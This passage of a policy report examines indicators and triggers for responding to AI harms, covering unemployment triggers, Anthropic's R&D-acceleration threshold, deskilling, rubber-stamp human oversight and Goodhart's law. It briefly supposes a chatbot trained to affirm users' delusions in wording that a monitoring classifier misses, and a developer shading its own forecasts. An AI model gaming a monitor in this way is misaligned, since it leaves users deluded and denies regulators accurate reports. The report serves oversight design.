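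The result depends even more on how likely the harm was before the alarm, which nobody knows. If serious displacement had a 10% chance of beginning each quarter, 64% of the original trigger's alarms would be correct. Someone who expects AI to replace most office workers soon and someone who doubts it can agree on how accurate a trigger is but disagree about whether to believe its alarm. The Tax Foundation, a US think tank, for example, argued when unemployment was 4.4% that it was misguided to design policy on the assumption that unprecedented disruption was imminent.

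### The case for automatic rules

The most obvious advantage of a trigger is speed. AI could displace workers before Congress agrees on a response, as Axios noted when it reported Schatz's plans. With a trigger, Congress debates the response earlier, at a calmer time when voters and companies don't yet know exactly who will lose.

Bores also argues that the chance to pass such a policy will disappear once many people have lost their jobs and wealth has become concentrated. Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their work on gradual disempowerment, in which people lose the power to correct a problem as it grows. If they are right, adopting a rule early is better than waiting for a better rule that Congress might never pass.

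People also know what to expect under a rule. Families can keep spending if they know benefits will last, and companies can plan for a tax whose rates are already set in law.

However, automatic payments are fast only if the payment systems work. Anthropic points out that many states still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems, which took months to deliver emergency extensions during the pandemic and made billions of dollars in improper payments. An automatic policy would help little if the indicator crossed its threshold in June and the first payments arrived in December.

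### The case against them

Official data arrive late and sometimes not at all. The US government publishes each month's unemployment rate in the following month, and a three-month average delays the signal further. In 2025, a 43-day government shutdown prevented the October household survey, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month. A law with a trigger needs to specify what happens when a figure is missing, or a shutdown could cut off help for the unemployed.

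Attributing job losses to AI is a harder problem to fix. A rule based on total unemployment doesn't require anyone to determine why jobs were lost, but it also responds to recessions that AI did not cause. A rule limited to job losses caused by AI requires someone to determine the cause in each case. From 1962, the US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme helped workers who lost their jobs because of imports, and the Labor Department had to investigate whether each group qualified. The programme stopped accepting new groups in July 2022, when its authorisation lapsed. Establishing that someone lost their job because of a chatbot rather than weak sales would be even harder than establishing that imports were responsible.

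Lobbyists would also concentrate on the definitions. Casar proposes to tax the higher of two amounts partly so that companies cannot avoid the tax by redefining a token. With a threshold of 5%, the choice between U-4 and the ordinary unemployment rate could decide whether a company's tax went up that year. Lobbying over such a detail costs a company little and is hard for the public to follow.

Some critics object to the policy rather than the trigger. In Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings warn that a tax on AI would slow its adoption but might not raise enough to deal with the national debt. They would rather reform capital taxes in general. Such a reform would raise more revenue if profits from AI grew, without needing an unemployment figure to trigger it.

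### A compulsory review

Crossing a threshold could instead require the government to investigate and respond publicly. Britain has such a rule for inflation. If inflation moves more than one percentage point above or below the 2% target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the bank intends to do.

False alarms do much less harm under this arrangement. In the example above, the government would hold 49 unnecessary reviews in 250 years, which is a small burden for 16 early warnings. Reviewers could also consider questions that no simple rule can handle, such as whether AI or interest rates caused a fall in hiring, and whether the damage looked temporary. Anthropic wants a small government unit to track AI's effects and identify early signals for a policy response, and such a unit could conduct the reviews.

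A threshold that only triggers a review may lead to no action. The Bank of England's governor wrote repeated letters while inflation was high in 2022 and 2023, but the letters did not themselves bring it down. To prevent delay, a law could set a 60-day deadline and start a modest policy if the government missed it. The law could also extend benefits automatically but require a vote on taxes or limits on AI. This division accounts for the harm from false alarms better than most of the 2026 proposals, which tie a whole package of policies to one threshold.

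### Stronger unemployment insurance now

Governments can avoid part of the problem by helping everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for strengthening the safety net now for this reason. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* describes a paper by Will Raderman and Alex Mechanick that also rejects limiting help to people who can prove that AI eliminated their job.

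U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's draft bill, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), takes much of this approach. It would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of regular benefits. It would also create a jobseeker's allowance for people the ordinary system leaves out, including gig workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). If the final rules covered graduates looking for a first job, the allowance could help on the second invented path, where every trigger failed.

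The draft bill keeps triggers for longer benefits, which could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). It also includes up to 26 extra weeks of support for people who retrain after losing their jobs to technological change, which again raises the problem of proving that technology caused the job loss. Blake thinks the bill is unlikely to pass because Wyden's party does not control the Senate.

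Better general insurance costs more to run than a policy that is never triggered, and it would not be enough in every case. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping displacement would require other policies. Insurance is designed on the assumption that most people will eventually find another job. If they did not, longer benefits would only delay the loss of their income.

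Any temporary extension of unemployment benefits also needs a rule for when to stop. A rule based only on the unemployment rate could end the help as conditions worsen, because the rate also falls when people give up looking for work. The Economic Policy Institute's earlier plan, *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks*, would reduce the extra weeks only if unemployment had fallen and the share of prime-age adults with a job had risen. In the lowest tier, that share would have to rise by at least 0.2 percentage points over three months.

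### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic has already met one AI-related threshold, though it concerns the speed of AI research rather than jobs. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which it meets if it observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

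Five days earlier, the independent evaluator METR had published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR, which had access to the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research, and concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

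A trigger that includes expectations can go off before the harm arrives, unlike one based on unemployment. But it depends on a forecast, and here the company bound by the rule made the forecast. A company that wanted to avoid the consequences could forecast less harm. Anthropic did the opposite, but it or another developer might not do so if more money were at stake.

METR's work was a partial check, because an outsider with access to the data reached its own figure. The public cannot repeat the check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up their research too. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgment of data they cannot see. For a trigger with legal force, a regulator would need access to the full evidence even if the public did not.

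### Skills and knowledge

No comparable trigger seems to exist for a population's loss of skill to AI or for a decline in the supply of reliable knowledge. The closest rules apply to individuals. An airline pilot who fails a regular proficiency check must have further training and pass another test before flying passengers again. In colonoscopy, US professional societies recommend a minimum adenoma detection rate of 35%, but doctors can use AI to meet that target, so a doctor could stay above it with AI while getting worse without it.

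Hospitals that pooled their results could use this target to respond to deskilling, by scheduling more unaided practice whenever the detection rate without AI fell below a set level. A false alarm would waste some training time, so they could safely make the response automatic.

When an indicator triggers serious consequences, people may falsify it. Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, US schools that missed their test targets two years in a row had to let pupils transfer elsewhere, and further failures brought harsher measures. In 2011, state investigators reported cheating at 44 Atlanta schools, where teachers had corrected pupils' answers or told them what to write, so the scores no longer measured what the children knew. A policy triggered by AI deskilling would create the same pressure to cheat if the people being assessed also ran the tests.

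Governments do not yet have a measure of harm to public knowledge that could serve as a trigger. A threshold on visits to Wikipedia could start a rescue of the site when people were merely reading its content elsewhere, and a threshold on an index of epistemic health would depend on the index's disputed weights. A narrow rule is more realistic. An election authority could test the main chatbots on registration deadlines every week before a vote, and require a company to correct its product or send voters to the official site whenever its error rate exceeded a fixed limit. The authority already knows the right answers, so it would not have to define epistemic health.

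## How to tell an indicator of harm from an indicator of adoption

A chatbot's error rate on voter registration deadlines measures harm fairly directly, because nobody benefits from a wrong date. Before basing a policy on most other AI indicators, policymakers need to check whether the number would rise if AI use rose and nobody were worse off. If it would, a rise alone does not show harm.

The share of scientific papers written with AI help, the Agent Delegability Index and the automation share of Claude conversations are indicators of adoption rather than harm, because they would rise even if everybody used AI well.

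Incident counts can also rise with adoption while total harm falls, although every incident is bad for someone. Suppose robotaxis drive 100 million miles a year and crash five times per million miles, while the human drivers they replace would have crashed eight times per million. The public record gains 500 robotaxi crashes, even though the total number of crashes falls by 300. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a full analysis has to subtract the harm that AI prevents by displacing other causes.

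The Stanford payroll gap has a related weakness. Suppose two groups of occupations, one exposed to AI and one not, each employ 100 young people. Ten people then move from exposed jobs to unexposed ones that they like just as much:

shortfall = 1 − (90 ÷ 110) = 18%

Nobody has lost work, but each person who moves lowers the first figure and raises the second. The real data show a shortfall of 19%, but total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%.

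Scores on tests taken without AI are a better indicator of harm, since they do not fall merely because more people use AI. They can still fall harmlessly if people give up a skill they no longer need. The unemployment rate also does not rise merely because more people use AI, but it is measured without reference to AI use, so it cannot show whether AI caused a rise.

### Empowering and disempowering use

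The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed metrics for gradual disempowerment do not separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, if everyone had AI write all their code, they would not necessarily lose any important power, and many would be glad of the help. The post argues that probably no simple measure of adoption clearly tracks disempowerment, and suggests combining such measures with other evidence.

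Researchers can interview people who use AI in the way that the metric counts. Two programmers may both have AI write all their code, but one decides what the program should do while the other accepts whatever the AI produces. An interviewer could tell them apart with a few questions. Interviews are too slow and expensive to repeat every month with thousands of people, but a few dozen could show what a rise in the monthly figure means.

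Asking people whether they feel disempowered is cheaper, but they may not know whether they are. The Turkish students who learned less with a chatbot did not notice, and Claude's users gave high ratings to conversations that could distort their judgment. Anthropic considers a core part of the problem to be the gap between how people see such conversations at the time and how they experience them later. A survey could therefore ask the same people twice, once soon after they take a chatbot's advice and again some months later.

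The post also suggests checking whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist is empowered if they can produce the picture they have in mind. Someone who prompts an image generator and picks the best result is doing something closer to curating. To measure the difference, researchers could ask artists to describe a picture before making it, then have strangers judge how well the result matches the description. The score could rise or fall as more artists used AI, so it would measure something that a count of users does not.

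The post also recommends mathematical definitions of power, which measure roughly how well someone could achieve a wide range of goals from their present position, but it warns against making such a measure the goal of an AI system. If an AI gave you a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons, you would score very high on such a measure but have very little power in practice. One commenter noted that software for editing sound waves directly lets a composer produce any sound, but a piano makes the right one much easier to find.

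### Testing the reviewers

The post's last remedy, for cases where people may be "rubber-stamping" an AI system's decisions, is to plant errors and count how many they miss, as airports do with baggage screeners.

An auditor who runs such a test also has to count false objections, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error but is no more useful than one who approves everything.

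A commenter welcomes the idea but points out two limits. Auditors will tend to plant errors that they already expect and that are easy to turn into a test. The test also leaves out institutional incentives, which can make oversight fail even when the reviewers are capable. The commenter's examples are organisations that won't respond because they fear legal liability and organisations that respond slowly to correctly identified failures.

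In an invented example, a hospital's reviewers notice 90% of planted errors. They report 60% of those they notice, because reports cause trouble, and managers correct half of the reported errors in time:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 27%

A test of the reviewers alone would give a score of 90%, but the hospital stops barely a quarter of the errors. A better test would follow each planted error until someone corrected it or a patient would have been harmed.

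Research on human oversight supports the reply. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe automated systems that include people only "to check a box", with no real provision for their independent judgment. They want anyone who relies on a human reviewer to give a substantive explanation of why the arrangement works. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls box-checking review "fictional human oversight" and recommends explicit tests of reviewing power. These tests would cover the reviewer's time, expertise, evidence, authority and incentives, and whether the institution can still slow, challenge or stop the system.

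Regulators will find it hard to set a pass mark for these requirements because, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes, the criteria for compliance are difficult to define in measurable terms. The paper also warns that organisations may use reviewers as scapegoats. A hospital that published only its reviewers' catch rate would make it easier to blame them, because the figures would leave out the managers who ignored the reports.

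Good review also gets more expensive as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research that found the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply when errors become rare. If checking one output takes five minutes, a reviewer spends 100 minutes for each error when one output in 20 is wrong, and 83 hours when one in 1,000 is wrong. An organisation may then rationally decide to rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures.

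The catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch, can fall while results improve. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors when 5% of outputs are wrong let through errors in 1% of outputs. Reviewers who catch only 20% when 0.1% are wrong let through errors in 0.08%. Customers are better off in the second case, even though reviewers have nearly stopped checking. The low catch rate still matters because nobody would be ready if a new version of the AI began to make more mistakes. An auditor needs both the catch rate and the rate of errors let through to tell whether customers are safe and whether people are still in control.

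### Comparison groups and earlier trends

Statistical methods can remove some of the other influences on an indicator. The most familiar method uses a comparison group of similar people or things that AI has affected less. For instance, search visits to German Wikipedia articles fell about two thirds as much as search visits to English ones, although most readers of the German articles did not yet see Google's AI answers.

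People who differ only in their use of AI are often hard to find. In a US survey that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 73% of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. A study that compared the health of users and non-users would partly compare college graduates with people who didn't finish high school. Parikh and colleagues suggest using sudden changes in policy instead. If a chatbot company tightened its safety filters in one country first, researchers could compare users there with users elsewhere.

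Data from before AI can show whether a problem began before its supposed cause. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used US unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely workers in 22 broad occupation groups were to be claiming benefits. This risk was usually 20% to 80% lower in occupations highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones, such as construction. The gap widened during the pandemic, when office workers could stay at home, and began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. In some quarters between 2023 and 2025, there was no gap.

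Frank and colleagues found a large and highly significant effect when they simply compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release. They then allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, which the Federal Reserve had begun to raise in March 2022. With that change, the terms for AI exposure after the release were no longer significant and explained less than an additional 0.1% of the variation in risk.

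This is good evidence against treating November 2022 as the start of the problem, but it does not show that AI had no effect later. Interest rates stayed high through 2023 and much of 2024, while chatbots were spreading, so a regression can't fully separate their effects. In California, Washington and Alaska, the risk for computer and mathematical workers did rise after the release.

Many new graduates do not appear in benefit records, so Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts, and these gaps also opened before ChatGPT's release. The Stanford payroll researchers, by contrast, found that controlling for sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed the gap among young workers. The two teams measured employment and interest-rate sensitivity differently, so the role of interest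 rates remains unsettled.

### Dose and response

If AI causes a harm, people with more exposure should usually suffer more of it. In the Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for distorted judgment, and signs that users had acted on it, mostly became more common as users appeared more dependent on the chatbot. But one AI model rated both dependence and potential harm from the same transcript, so a desperate tone could have raised both scores. Independent measurements would be more convincing, such as hours of use from an app's records and separate interviews about decisions users regret.

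Parikh and colleagues warn that the relationship may also change direction, with moderate use of AI being beneficial and heavy use harmful. In an invented example, 10% of people are depressed before chatbots exist. Later, a third of the population uses them moderately and another third heavily. Depression falls to 7% among moderate users, rises to 13% among heavy users and stays at 10% among everyone else. The national average is still 10%, so a government that watched only the average would miss the harm to heavy users.

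### Negative controls

OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a textbook chapter from an international network that studies health records, describes a further check called a negative control, which is an exposure and an outcome that researchers believe have no causal connection. If the method finds a connection anyway, something is wrong with the method or the data. In a 2008 study of childhood illnesses and multiple sclerosis, Zaadstra and colleagues also asked patients about broken arms, concussions and tonsil operations. None of these should cause the disease, but two of the three were associated with it.

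For AI, the control can be an outcome that AI use should not affect. In an invented example, a health insurer adds a chatbot to its app. Two years later, anxiety diagnoses have risen by 50% among teenagers who use the chatbot every day and by 5% among other teenagers. To test newspaper reports that chatbots are making children anxious, a statistician checks diagnoses of hay fever, which a chatbot cannot cause.

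| Diagnoses per 1,000 teenagers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, daily users | 40 | 60 | × 1.50 |
| Anxiety, others | 40 | 42 | × 1.05 |
| Hay fever, daily users | 50 | 70 | × 1.40 |
| Hay fever, others | 50 | 52.5 | × 1.05 |

Hay fever has risen among daily users almost as much as anxiety. It turns out that the app also books doctors' appointments, so daily users see a doctor more often and receive more diagnoses of every kind. The statistician can use hay fever to estimate this effect and remove it:

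excess rise in anxiety = 1.50 ÷ 1.05 = 1.43
excess rise in hay fever = 1.40 ÷ 1.05 = 1.33
remaining rise in anxiety = 1.43 ÷ 1.33 = 1.07

If anxiety diagnoses among daily users had followed the trend among other teenagers, there would have been 42 per 1,000 rather than 60, so the excess is 43%. Easier booking accounts for 14 of the 18 extra diagnoses, which raises the expected number to 56 and cuts the excess to 7%. Those 14 may be a benefit if the teenagers needed help and would not otherwise have got it.

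The correction assumes that easier booking raises diagnoses of both conditions equally. If anxious teenagers particularly dislike telephoning a surgery, the app would raise anxiety diagnoses more than hay fever diagnoses, and the last four might disappear. If the chatbot often told people with a runny nose to see a doctor about hay fever, AI would affect the control too, and the statistician would subtract too much. Using several unrelated conditions as controls would make either mistake easier to spot.

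### Two measures with opposite biases

When every available measure is biased, it helps to have two with opposite biases. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its doctors have become worse at finding growths without AI. Their results on days when the software is off may exaggerate the loss, because doctors used to its help may pay less attention. A formal test on recorded examinations may understate the loss, because people concentrate harder during a test.

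If detection fell by six points on ordinary days and by two points in the formal test, the loss of skill would probably be between two and six points. If it fell only on ordinary days, inattention would be the more likely explanation, and the hospital might need to change how it organises the work rather than retrain anyone. An average of the two results would not show which of these patterns had occurred.

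### When everyone is exposed

Always requiring a comparison group can lead to the opposite error, which is missing a real harm because it affects everyone. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained this in 1985 by imagining a country where everybody smokes 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers comparing individuals there could not find a link between smoking and lung cancer, and would conclude that the disease was genetic.

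Parikh and colleagues distinguish personal exposure, which comes from using AI directly, from "ambient" exposure. A person who has never opened ChatGPT may still have an AI system decide their insurance claim or choose the posts they see. One person's use can also change what other people see, so people who don't use AI are never a completely separate comparison group. Comparing countries with different rules may work better than comparing individuals within one country. Researchers can also record a baseline before a new system reaches everyone.

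The same problem affects the payroll data. If firms in every industry stopped hiring young people because they expected AI to improve, employment would fall in exposed and unexposed jobs alike, and the gap between the two would stay at zero.

Dividing harm by use can hide growth in total harm. In one year, the trend in chatbots' responses to suicidal users counted as "mitigating" even though the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the remedy depends on why the total is growing. If more people are exposed, limits on deployment or access may work best. If each use is becoming more harmful, the remedy has to address how the harm occurs.

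Adoption itself causes some harms. Loan officers replaced by AI at one bank can look for work at another, but if every bank replaces them, they have no other bank to go to, and as a group they lose the bargaining power that came from being needed. The gradual disempowerment argument is about this kind of change. Adjusting for adoption would remove these harms from the figures, so a statistics office should publish both the total and the adjusted rate and explain what each should be used for.

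### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Even a good indicator can lose its value when money or jobs depend on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Around the same time, the psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt both the number and the activity it is meant to monitor.

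Waiting times at US veterans' hospitals are a well-documented example. The Department of Veterans Affairs had a target of 14 days for an appointment, and managers' awards and pay rises depended partly on waiting times. In May 2014 the department's inspector general reported on 226 veterans in Phoenix who had sought a first primary care appointment. The hospital's figures showed an average wait of 24 days, but the investigators found that it was 115. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting for care but were not on the official list.

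The average no longer showed how long people waited, which is the failure Goodhart's law describes. Campbell's law also covers damage to the work itself, and here veterans missing from the list risked being forgotten.

An indicator can stop measuring harm accurately even if no one falsifies data. Suppose a regulator fined AI companies according to how often a classifier detected their chatbots supporting users' delusions. A company might train its chatbot to stop answering delusional claims with "CONFIRMED" and instead agree in milder language that the classifier missed. The official rate would fall even though users would be just as deluded.

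AI companies have the most influence over chat-log rates and usage indices because they design the product, choose the classifier and decide which week to sample. Parikh and colleagues contrast this with drug and environmental research, where reporting rules give outside researchers independent access to data.

Employers control what they say about the causes of layoffs, and they could change job titles so that fewer of their staff appeared to work in exposed occupations. US employers also have a reason to contest unemployment claims, because their unemployment taxes often rise when former staff collect benefits. Thousands of firms responding to that incentive could change a state's total, though a single firm would have little effect.

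Schools and hospitals could coach people for unaided tests or leave out weak performers if their funding depended on the scores. Campaigners or companies could flood a news-based incident database with reports that supported their case. The national unemployment rate is much harder to manipulate, because government interviewers survey a sample of households, and neither group gains from a particular answer.

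Some of these problems have simple remedies. An outside body can run the tests without warning and change the questions each time. It can also track a second measure that carries no rewards. If the official score improves and the second does not, somebody is probably gaming the official one.

### The cases compared

An indicator can justify a stronger response when little else could move it, few people could manipulate it and a false alarm would do little harm. An inquiry commits a government only to look for the cause. A government can easily stop a reversible measure, such as temporary help for job seekers, if the alarm proves false. An automatic measure starts without a new decision, so its indicator should be hard to dispute and the measure should do little damage if it starts by mistake.

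Reporting delays also limit the choice of indicator. In the self-driving car data that Abraham and colleagues studied, reports appeared an average of 170 days after the incident, which is too late for an early warning but soon enough for an investigation.

| Case | What it measures | Main confounder | Delay | Who controls the data | Strongest response it could justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News-based incident databases | Harms that journalists report | Press attention and growth in use | Often months | Volunteer contributors and editors | Inquiry |
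| Compulsory crash reports | Collisions, compared with miles driven | Changes in where and when the cars drive | Ten days for crashes, up to a year for mileage | Regulators, from company reports | Reversible: suspend a permit |
| Chat logs | Signs of distress or lost judgment | Who uses the chatbot and what they reveal | Weeks or months, as the company chooses | AI companies | Inquiry |
| Delegation indices | Work that AI could do or that people hand to it | Product changes and the model that rates the tasks | One month or more | AI companies and researchers | Inquiry |
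| Payroll data | Young people's employment in exposed jobs | Education, interest rates and moves between occupations | One to two months | A payroll company | Reversible: help with first jobs |
| Unemployment claims by occupation | Job losses in exposed occupations | A slump in the technology industry | Weeks | State government | Reversible: send job advisers |
| Unaided tests at work | Skill without AI | Hidden AI use and extra effort on test days | Days | Employers, unless outsiders run the tests | Automatic: more practice |
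| International school tests | Students' skill without AI | Trends older than chatbots | About a year | The OECD and governments | Inquiry |
| Visits to Wikipedia | Reading on the site | Bots, and people who read the content elsewhere | Weeks | The Wikimedia Foundation | Inquiry |
| Chatbot tests on voting rules | Wrong answers to fixed questions | Choice of questions and product version | Days | Whoever runs the test | Automatic: correct the answer or send voters to the official site |
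| Unemployment triggers | People looking for work | Recessions that AI did not cause | About a month, plus any averaging period | Government statisticians | Automatic: longer benefits |
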